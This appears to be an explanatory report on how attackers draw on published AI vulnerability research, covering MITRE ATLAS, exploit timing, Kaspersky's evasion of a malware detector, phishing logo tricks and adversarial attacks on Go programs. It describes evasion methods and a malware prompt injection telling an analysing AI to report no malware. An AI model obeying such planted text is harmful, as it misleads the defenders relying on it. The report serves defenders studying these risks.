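# How attackers use published analyses of AI weaknesses to plan attacks on AI systems

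## What is published about weaknesses in AI systems, and how an attacker might use it

In 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, about 20 hours after its maintainers published a notice describing the flaw. Researchers, software maintainers and governments publish much about how AI systems fail, mostly so that operators can fix or protect their systems, but attackers can read it too. A public vulnerability analysis is any published account of how to make an AI system fail, such as a scientific paper, attack code, a security notice, a software fix or a table of test results.

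Reading published analyses saves an attacker the most uncertain part of the work, which is finding out whether a weakness exists. The attacker still has to learn what the target runs, find a publication that covers it, make the attack work outside the original test conditions, and finish before the target's owner fixes the problem.

The main public record of attempts to attack AI systems is ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques and case studies kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It also formally defines the use of published weaknesses.

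### Kinds of publication

A research paper usually gives the fullest account of a weakness, including the attack method, the models the researchers tested, and how often the attack worked. Many researchers also release their code. Code that shows a flaw can be exploited is called a proof of concept. It lets more people use the finding, because they only have to adapt the code instead of rebuilding the attack from the paper.

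An advisory is a maintainer's public notice that its software has a security flaw. It usually lists the affected versions and explains how the flaw works, since an administrator needs both to judge the danger. Many advisories come with a CVE number, an identifier in the public numbering system for known software flaws; Langflow's is CVE-2026-33017. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

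Even when a patch comes without an explanation, anyone who can compare the program before and after the change can often work out what flaw it fixed. This complicates coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed date. A case study in the July 2026 edition of ATLAS (MITRE, 2026) concerns a flaw in a tool that lets Anthropic's coding agent work on projects hosted on GitHub. Microsoft's researchers reported it to Anthropic on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on May 5, a month before Microsoft published its account on June 5.

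In a robustness test, testers run a fixed set of attacks against named models and report how often each model fails. The testers intend the scores to help buyers and developers, but an attacker could also use them to choose a target.

The same weakness is often published in several forms. In 2019, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security found a way to get malicious emails past ProofPoint's filter. The finding appeared as a conference talk, as code and as a CVE record, so the weakness has three possible publication dates.

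### Models, services and libraries

What an attacker can do with a publication depends a good deal on the kind of thing it describes.

A model is the trained part of an AI system, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A model that detects malware may classify a malicious file as safe after someone adds harmless-looking material to the file. A chatbot may answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt that gets such an answer is called a jailbreak. Because no single line of code causes these weaknesses, the developer has to retrain the model or put a filter around it, and either repair may only partly work.

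An attacker can sometimes develop an attack without seeing inside the target model or practising on it. In a 2020 case recorded by MITRE, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent sentences to public translation services and used the translations to train its own model to imitate them. The group found inputs that fooled the imitation, then sent them to Google Translate and Systran, which dropped sentences, changed words the group had targeted and produced vulgar output. A stand-in used to develop an attack is called a proxy model, and when an attack developed on one model also works on another, this is called transfer. Because of transfer, a paper about one company's model can matter to another company's customers.

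A hosted service is a model that customers use over the internet without having a copy of the software, together with what its provider has built around it, such as accounts, filters, memory and connections to a user's email. The typical weakness here is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in an application's input as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The security company Radware showed in 2025 that instructions hidden in an email could make ChatGPT gather data from the accounts a user had connected to it and send the data out. Radware's researchers got around a control that OpenAI had already added against one way of doing this. A provider can change a hosted service for every customer at once without announcing it, so a published attack may stop working without outsiders knowing when.

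A software library is code that other people install and run inside their own systems. Examples include Langflow and the programs that load models and serve them to users. Their flaws are mostly ordinary software flaws with precise locations and version numbers, and a maintainer can fix one completely. But the fix protects only operators who install it, so an advisory stays useful to attackers as long as some operators run the old version.

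### The technique in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base built on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both sort attacks into tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving those goals. One tactic is Reconnaissance, gathering information to plan later operations. It includes the technique "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" (AML.T0001). Older documents list this technique as "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis", the name in a copy held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

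In MITRE's definition of *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis*, an attacker who has already identified a target "will likely try" to find existing work on the weaknesses of that class of models. The search covers academic papers and finished implementations of the attacks in them. The attacker may then obtain an existing implementation or, "if necessary", develop a new attack. MITRE places both options under its next tactic, Resource Development, in which attackers assemble the tools and accounts they will need.

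The case studies support the two paths better than the search that is supposed to come before them. In the July 2026 data, MITRE lists three cases in which someone obtained a ready-made attack tool and five in which someone developed a new attack on a model. Only one of these eight cases also includes a search for published weaknesses. It was an exercise in which researchers wrote their own attack on Kaspersky's malware detector. No case study combines the search with obtaining an existing tool, the path that most worries critics of open publication.

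Two of the three cases with ready-made tools were real incidents. In one, somebody flooded a virus-sharing platform with altered copies of a ransomware sample, made with a publicly available program for rewriting executable files. In the other, two people in China got past the facial recognition on a local government's tax system, partly with software that turns still photographs into moving faces. They then set up a shell company, sent invoices through the system to supposed clients and fraudulently collected $77 million. Neither account covers how the attackers found their tools.

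AML.T0001 is easy to confuse with AML.T0000, "Search Open Technical Databases", because an attacker may read the same preprint sites for both. Someone using AML.T0000 wants to know which AI the victim uses, where, and on what design. The best sources are often the victim's own papers, blogs and patents. The security firm Skylight Cyber, for instance, studied public talks and patent filings by Cylance before getting past Cylance's malware detector in 2019, and the Berkeley group read research papers to learn which datasets and model designs the translation services used. Someone using AML.T0001 is looking for ways to break that kind of system, and can find them in work by people who know nothing about the victim.

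An attacker generally needs both published research on a weakness and evidence that it applies to the target. MITRE's advice to defenders on AML.T0001 is therefore to limit what they disclose about the AI systems they have in production, so that an attacker cannot connect public research to the target. This is more practical for a company with a private malware filter than for the operator of a well-known open-source package, because outsiders may be able to tell who uses it.

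### How strong MITRE's evidence is

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence behind it, using three grades set out in its *Updates* (2025). A feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A demonstrated technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. A realized technique is one that an attacker has used in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by grade to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

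The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue lists AML.T0001 as Demonstrated, one step short of Realized. Two of its 68 case studies include the technique, and both are exercises. One is the attack on Kaspersky's detector, and the other is a test in which someone got the maths website MathGPT to run code of the tester's choosing. Both were among the 33 case studies in the catalogue in September 2025. None of the 35 case studies MITRE has added since, many of them about AI agents, includes the technique. The catalogue now has monthly releases, so these figures may change.

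Two out of 68 looks like evidence that attackers seldom bother with published research. It is weak evidence for that, for a few reasons.

MITRE's definition of this technique is narrower than what attackers do. It refers to weaknesses in "common AI models", a poor fit for an attacker who reads an advisory about a software library. Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, a newsletter guide to the catalogue, describes the technique more broadly, including weaknesses in services and providers, but the catalogue's case studies do not apply it that way. In one, thieves broke into systems through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, found cloud credentials there and used them to run AI models at the victims' expense. The flaw has a CVE number from 2021, but MITRE classes the break-in as exploitation of a public-facing application and does not list a search for published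 weaknesses. The same is true of ShadowRay, the case study of attacks on exposed servers running the AI software Ray.

Analysts also cannot see what an attacker has read, because reading a paper leaves nothing on the victim's machines. An investigator who arrives after a crime finds files, commands and network traffic, whereas a red team documents its work from the first day, including its literature review. The neighbouring technique, AML.T0000, shows the same pattern. All nine case studies that include it or one of its sub-techniques describe work by researchers or red teams. By contrast, MITRE grades the acquisition of public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as Realized, and an investigation can turn up a downloaded model.

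So the Demonstrated grade is about right for what MITRE can document, but probably too low for what attackers do. How much too low has to be judged case by case, and in most cases the attacker has left no statement to judge by.

### Signs that an attacker relied on a publication

The strongest evidence that an attacker used published research is the attacker's own account. The Kaspersky and MathGPT exercises have the tag because the people who carried them out described what they had read. Without such an account, an investigator relies on the timing of the attack, its resemblance to the published details, and the absence of earlier attacks.

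Timing is the most commonly reported evidence that a publication led to an attack. Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's publication and the first observed attempt to exploit it, and a short interval suggests that the publication prompted the attack. As a rough calculation, if an attacker had found a flaw independently and was equally likely to start using it at any hour of a given year, the chance of starting within 20 hours after the advisory would be 20 in 8,760, or about 1 in 440, so coincidence is a poor explanation for a case like Langflow's.

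An attack may closely follow an advisory even if the attacker did not learn of the flaw from it, and coincidence is not the main reason. An attacker who already knew about the flaw has a reason to hurry once the advisory appears, because operators will start to patch. The maintainer may have published the advisory because attacks had already begun. The patch may have been visible for days before the advisory, or the private report may have leaked, so the interval is measured from the wrong event. Automated scanners also probe new machines around the clock, and a careless analyst can mistake this for a reaction to the advisory. A short interval makes it likely that the publication affected the timing of the attack, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker learned of the flaw from it.

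Similarities between an attack and a publication can show whether the attack drew on it, but a match in the weak point itself proves nothing about sources, because anyone who exploits the flaw has to use it. The match has to be in details the attacker was free to choose, such as an arbitrary file name, an unnecessary step, or a spelling mistake carried over from a proof of concept. If the publication was an advisory without code, there may be few details of this kind. If the attack is a prompt, its wording may have passed through forums and tutorials for years, and its first author may be impossible to identify. Even an exact copy doesn't show that the attacker read the publication, since they may have bought a tool from someone who did, though the publication would still be a cause of the attack.

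The third sign is that nobody saw the flaw exploited before its publication. Much of this evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that defenders leave open to record attacks. A honeypot records only attacks on the software it imitates, and defenders tend to imitate a little-known AI tool only after an advisory has drawn attention to it, so honeypots would usually miss earlier attacks. An attacker with a private flaw and a few valuable targets would also have no reason to use it on random machines. CISA's KEV catalogue doesn't fill the gap. It confirms that attackers have used a flaw, but the date on each entry is when CISA added it, which can be long after the first attack.

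The three signs are stronger evidence together than separately, though by less than it might seem, because one situation can produce all of them. An attacker might hold a flaw privately, use it sparingly for months, and begin mass attacks the day the advisory comes out, switching to the public proof of concept because it is free and doesn't identify them. The attacks then follow quickly, the code matches, and no one has seen an earlier attack, even though the attacker learned nothing from the publication. This is presumably rarer than an attacker reading an advisory and trying what it describes, but an investigator who has only these three signs cannot rule it out.

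Some targets leave more of these signs than others. A library flaw usually has a dated advisory, numbered versions, and software that a defender can set up as a decoy, and outsiders can check all three. For a hosted service, the provider holds the logs, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to release. An attack on a model may leave only a strange input and a wrong answer, with no CVE number to mark when the weakness was disclosed. Well-documented cases of quick exploitation therefore come mostly from libraries, but this doesn't mean that attackers read less about models.

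## Malware and phishing detectors: a researchers' attack and what criminals did

Security companies use AI models to block malware and phishing sites (sites that imitate a known brand to collect passwords and card details), so the people behind them have a steady reason to fool those models. If attackers make much use of published research on fooling models, their attacks on these detectors should show it. In 2021, researchers at the security company Kaspersky read the published attacks on malware detectors and adapted them to a detector of their own. A year later, a study of phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector found that criminals had done so by blurring and cropping logos.

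### Kaspersky's attack on a malware detector

Kaspersky's researchers started by reviewing earlier attacks, which is why MITRE lists the exercise under its technique for searching published weaknesses. Much of that literature came from image recognition, where small changes to a photograph can make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. Several groups had applied the idea to programs. Programs are harder to alter than pictures because one wrong byte can stop them from running, so these groups looked for changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. One group added pieces of harmless files to malware and recombined the most successful sets over many rounds. Another replaced instructions with equivalent ones and kept each change that brought the detector closer to misclassifying the program.

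The Kaspersky team found a gap in this work. The first group had reported an average success rate across the products on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products. An average reveals little about how the attack did against the best products, and since antivirus products also use older methods, nobody could tell whether the attack had beaten their machine learning or something else. Other groups had tested their attacks only on publicly available models. The team had methods from the review but no assurance that they worked on a commercial detector, and MITRE records the same doubt.

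The team's method uses gradients. A gradient is a set of numbers, computed from the model's internals, that measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would shift the model's verdict. An attacker can use it to change the input in small steps towards a "harmless" verdict instead of guessing.

Kaspersky's kind of detector judges a file by a fixed list of measurements, called features, such as its size, statistics about its sections and the text it contains. Software on the customer's computer extracts these features, and the detector does not read the whole file. An attacker who knows the features knows what to change. The team modified a published step-by-step procedure so that after each step the measurements returned to values that a real file could have. The team also allowed only additions to a file, because adding material to a program usually doesn't stop it from running.

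The team attacked a simple network that it had built to resemble the detector Kaspersky sells. It trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. When set to raise a false alarm on only about one harmless file in 100,000, the network caught about 60% of the malware in a test collection.

With full knowledge of the network, the team got about 89% of the malicious files that the network had been catching to evade detection. That would cut its detection rate from 60% to roughly 7%. Changing only the text in the files worked for 80% of them, and changing only the section statistics worked for 73%.

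As a shortcut, the team averaged the added material from its successful attacks into a single block that an attacker could attach to any file, but it worked for only 17% of files. Using several blocks, each for a different group of files, raised the figure to between 25% and 30%. So the added material largely had to be calculated for each file against a model, and a reader of the write-up could not simply copy the result.

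An outsider would not have the model if it ran on the company's servers, as is common. But an outsider can take apart the software that computes the features, scan any file with the product and note the verdict. To imitate an outsider, the team collected new files, labelled them with verdicts from both the full product and the network itself, and trained proxy models of several designs on the labelled files. Attacks developed on the proxies worked about as well against the original network as the direct attack had, and sometimes better, though they took more steps.

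Attacks often transfer less well than this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Kaspersky's proxies used the same features as the target, and their training labels came from the target or the product around it. An outsider could get both only after a lot of reverse engineering and scanning, whereas Kaspersky's own staff presumably already knew the features.

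MITRE's summary goes slightly further than Kaspersky's write-up. MITRE says the researchers tested the finished files against the anti-malware product itself, but the percentages in the write-up are for the look-alike network. The researchers also edited the list of measurements directly, and for text they changed single entries without finding the words that would produce them. They report that this simplification had almost no effect on the outcome.

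Kaspersky says that fooling the model would not by itself get malware past its products, because they also rely on detection rules, other models, analysis of a program's behaviour and human analysts. The company is judging its own product, and the exercise did not test this claim, but it is plausible because the model alone caught only about 60% of what the full product caught.

The team also tested defences, most of them from the literature, but these were less successful than the attacks. Training a second model on the scores of the first did not help, and neither did training on files with random additions. Running the model several times with random parts switched off, and looking for unstable verdicts, caught half of the altered files but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones. If it flagged harmless files at anything like that rate, no company aiming for one false alarm in 100,000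 could use it. The team also described a network built so that adding material to a file can only make it look more suspicious, which would rule out this particular attack.

In one earlier case, the published research would have been more useful to the defender than to the attacker. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's malware detector by adding text that the detector treated as a sign of a safe file. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which researchers had published in 2005 and for which several countermeasures existed.

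### Phishing pages with altered logos

No attacker in the phishing case has described what they read, so the evidence is the phishing pages. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. The detector used deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition.

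*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a later study with three of the same authors, explains how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares the look of a page with the genuine websites of the brands it tracks. It passes pages identical to a genuine site, classes pages that closely resemble one without being identical as phishing, and treats pages that resemble none as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for the company's staff to check.

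In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were pages unlike anything in its training data, so the attackers may not have needed any trick at all. The group then looked closely at a small part of the remainder, and the companion website to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* holds screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. MITRE's case study lists what had been done to the logos and the text around them:

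| Change to the page | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Brand name restyled | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Logo cropped | 20 |
| Brand name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| Logo swapped for another | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Login obscured | 6 |
| Parts masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several changes. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that people have known these techniques for decades. None of the techniques requires a copy of the model, a proxy or any mathematics. MITRE reports that the pages got past only the model that looks for imitated brands, and that other components, which check for different signs of phishing, flagged them.

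The criminals may not have been trying to fool a model. A blurred logo could be an attempt to confuse image recognition or just a bad copy made in a hurry. MITRE describes the changes as apparent attempts at evasion, while Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not predict. Neither explanation suggests that the criminals had studied attack papers.

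A phisher also has to fool a person, which most attack papers leave out. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of screenshots of phishing pages that a company's detector had failed to classify with confidence in late 2022. Most were so poorly made that they would probably have made a visitor suspicious. The researchers showed a mixture of good and bad ones to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, and others fooled few. So a distortion that helps a page evade the detector may also make it fool fewer people, and the pages that matter most to a defender are the few that fool both the detector and people.

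### The argument that attackers do not need research

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made this argument before either case, using the example of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People on Twitter posted pictures that fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably knew nothing about machine learning and had no access to the model beyond the app. Academic researchers at the time mostly limited their attacks to changes too small to notice, but the people on Twitter had no reason to do so.

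Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from a computed attack on a model. Over the same period, researchers were producing many such attacks. Of 1,549 papers accepted at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

Their explanation is economic. An attacker picks the working method that takes the least money and effort, and academic measurements miss most of that. Research papers usually count queries, the number of times an attacker has to submit something to the model. Of the 88 papers, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted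 its solutions first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He says that computing an attack takes little effort, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no shared feature a defender could use to recognise them all. If Berlin is right, a paper that includes an attack algorithm saves a criminal relatively little work.

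How much an attacker can learn from a target also varies. Antivirus software gives a verdict on any file its user scans, and Kaspersky's proxy attack relied on those verdicts. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The outcome depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know which part of a message caused it, or that a model was involved.

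Raff and colleagues examined the supposed real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. They dropped cases that lacked outside documentation or had relied on human effort alone, and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. This left eight cases. Three were academic demonstrations: imitating commercial translation services, defeating face recognition with a printed pattern worn on a hat, and attacking a system that identifies speakers by voice. In three more, including the Cylance case and the ProofPoint email filter, outsiders had reported a weakness to a company.

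Only two of the cases involved somebody acting for gain against the owner's wishes. One was the fraud on the Chinese tax system. The other was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. Neither involved the computed attacks that most of the literature studies. Raff and colleagues had excluded purely manual attacks, so their selection favoured sophisticated ones, but they still found no criminal using one.

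The researchers also give reasons why criminals would not bother with such attacks. Cheap "packing" software, which scrambles a program's contents, gets malware past antivirus products without using machine learning. Someone who has broken into a hospital and wants to falsify a diagnosis can edit the patient's record, which is easier than altering a scan so that a model misreads it. In an identity-check case from MITRE's catalogue, a man used forged documents and photographs of himself in wigs to collect at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits from California.

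This evidence supports the claim that ordinary criminals don't need academic attacks. It is weaker evidence on whether they read published work, because publications also describe simple tricks, and a phisher who crops a logo may have learned that from a blog post. MITRE's table of logo changes is now one of those publications. It would not be a very good guide for attackers, since it shows how often each change appeared among pages that had confused the detector, not how often each change succeeds.

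### Evasion that nobody notices

Sophisticated attacks might be missing from the record because they evade detection. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may be computing gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could recognise such attacks.

Their phishing sample could not show whether criminals were altering pages skilfully, because it included only pages the detector could not classify with confidence. A skilfully altered page would have scored as clearly harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. The AI Incident Database has a similar limitation, since it holds only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

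On the other hand, much crime reveals itself in the end. Ransomware demands payment, and phishing victims find money missing, so analysts eventually see the files and pages. An attack like Kaspersky's leaves added material in a file, which an analyst can find, but the analyst may not be able to tell how the attacker chose it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients. It models them as making random changes and keeping the best, and leaves the rest of the attack much the same. Files altered with and without gradients could therefore look alike.

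The objection is therefore weak for mass crime, where simple tricks still work and failures become known. It is stronger for an intelligence service that has a few targets and wants to stay unnoticed, but these studies offer almost no evidence either way about such attackers.

The uncertainty affects how much defenders should spend. Hardening a model against attack usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues use a simple calculation to compare this loss with the errors that attacks cause. If all mistakes are equally harmful and hardening adds no training expense, it is worthwhile only when *z* is smaller than *p* × *A*, where *z* is the accuracy lost by hardening, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened version must be more than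 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one percentage point.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a successful attack. Raff and colleagues use the example of a loan: an honest borrower approved by mistake may still repay, while a fraudster has moved the money abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same formula allows a loss of nearly 9 percentage points. They also estimate that hardening can take 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation in training, which weighs against it.

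The formula also needs a value for *p*, but a company cannot count the attacks it has not seen. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which puts a probable upper limit on *p*. Unlike the queue of doubtful phishing pages, a random sample includes pages the model was confident about.

### What has changed since 2023

These studies describe the situation up to about 2023. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues expressed a common view of the time, that such attacks had posed no significant threat to complex real-world systems outside the laboratory. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that watches network traffic for intruders. It cites earlier work by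 Apruzzese and others for this, so it is weak evidence about what attackers have done since. Its technical reasons still hold for that kind of system. Outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and they can alter network traffic only within narrow limits.

Some security tools now use a language model to judge suspicious programs, and an attacker can address such a model in ordinary words, without any mathematics. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported a malware prototype, called Skynet, that contained a prompt injection telling any AI that analysed it to disregard its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The injection opened with a stock phrase that had been public for years. MITRE, which lists the case as an incident, notes that the injection did not work on the models Check Point tried. The program was unfinished, and its author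 is unknown. Still, the case comes closer than the phishing pages to a malware author using a published attack against an AI detector.

Criminals can also buy tools they would once have had to build. In October 2024, researchers at Cato Networks described ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that forges identity documents and makes matching deepfake videos to get past the face checks financial companies use when someone opens an account. Buyers do not need to know how face recognition fails, because the seller has already done the engineering that Berlin considered the expensive part. AI systems that write code have since made that kind of work cheaper.

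Raff and colleagues argued that as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They advised governments, banks and suppliers of models to be the first to prepare. They saw the clearest need for hardened models where a company ships the model to its customers, as Cylance did, because an attacker can then spend as long as they like taking the product apart.

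## A published weakness in Go programs, and the players who learned it

An attack on programs that play the board game Go was easier to pass on than Kaspersky's attack on a malware detector. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Within months one of the researchers, a strong amateur player, had learned the method from records of the opponent's games and was using it to win without a computer's help.

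### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The network learned by playing millions of games against itself. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it.

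Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let their attacking program do only what an owner of such a copy can do, which is enter any position and see the network's output. Unlike Kaspersky's gradient method, theirs did not need the network's internals. They had a small random network play a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

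The first attacker exploited passing. A Go player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against it. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers blocked the attack with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness. Passing is the best move in some positions, and another attacker learned to set those up.

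The researchers then repeated the training against the repaired program and got a much stronger attack. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a ring that joins up with itself. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attack worked with or without the passing rule. These are the results without it:

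| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. The researchers let it search a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

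Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 14% of the compute the researchers estimated for training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with under 8%, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14% to 10%.

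The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a co-author and novice player, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### From game records to human players

Kellin Pelrine, another co-author, studied the records of the attacker's games and then tried the strategy alone. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists the results. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that the team had not built and that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. Pelrine lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top human to beat practically anyone. Against Leela Zero, an independently trained program, Pelrine won six of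 nine games at 4,096 visits. The page also lists one win each over KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, which shows that a person can win at that setting but not how often.

The attacking program did less well against other Go programs. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions often did not match its opponents' replies. Leela Zero also searched more in these games than in Pelrine's series, so the win rates are not strictly comparable, but it seems likely that Pelrine learned the general idea, while the program had also learned details specific to KataGo. Even 5 wins in 142 are remarkable for a player of novice strength, because the best humans almost never beat these programs.

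The method soon circulated in plain language. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to a person. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* passed on a Financial Times report of Pelrine's wins. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives short instructions for the strategy. The post also warns that most readers could not carry it out, and estimates that Pelrine is about as strong at Go as an international master is at chess.

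Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team reproduced the human version of the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo this way in games with a nine-stone handicap. These reports don't include game counts, so it is unclear how reliably the players won. The win over FineArt is the most relevant to security because its owner, the Chinese company Tencent, does not publish the program. KataGo served as a proxy, and the weakness learned on it transferred to a program that outsiders could not inspect.

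The publication probably led to these wins. Pelrine has described how he prepared for his. The other players won after the paper came out, using a very unusual strategy. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weakness. Someone could have found it independently in the few months after publication, but that is hard to believe when players had missed it for three years.

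### Repairing the published example

The researchers gave their game records to David Wu, who created KataGo. In mid-December 2022, Wu began using hand-picked and hand-edited positions with such rings as the starting point for 0.08% of KataGo's training games. Players online found further variants, which Wu added, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The public discussion that taught people the attack therefore also supplied training positions for the defence.

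By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time by training new attackers against the defended program. The first was Wu's continued retraining. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from,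 as a share of the program's.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
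| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu's retraining worked against the attacks it included. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained their May 2023 attacker for only 293 more GPU-days, and it beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring. A human player who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo seems to have learned each variant more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo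 began releasing in May 2024.

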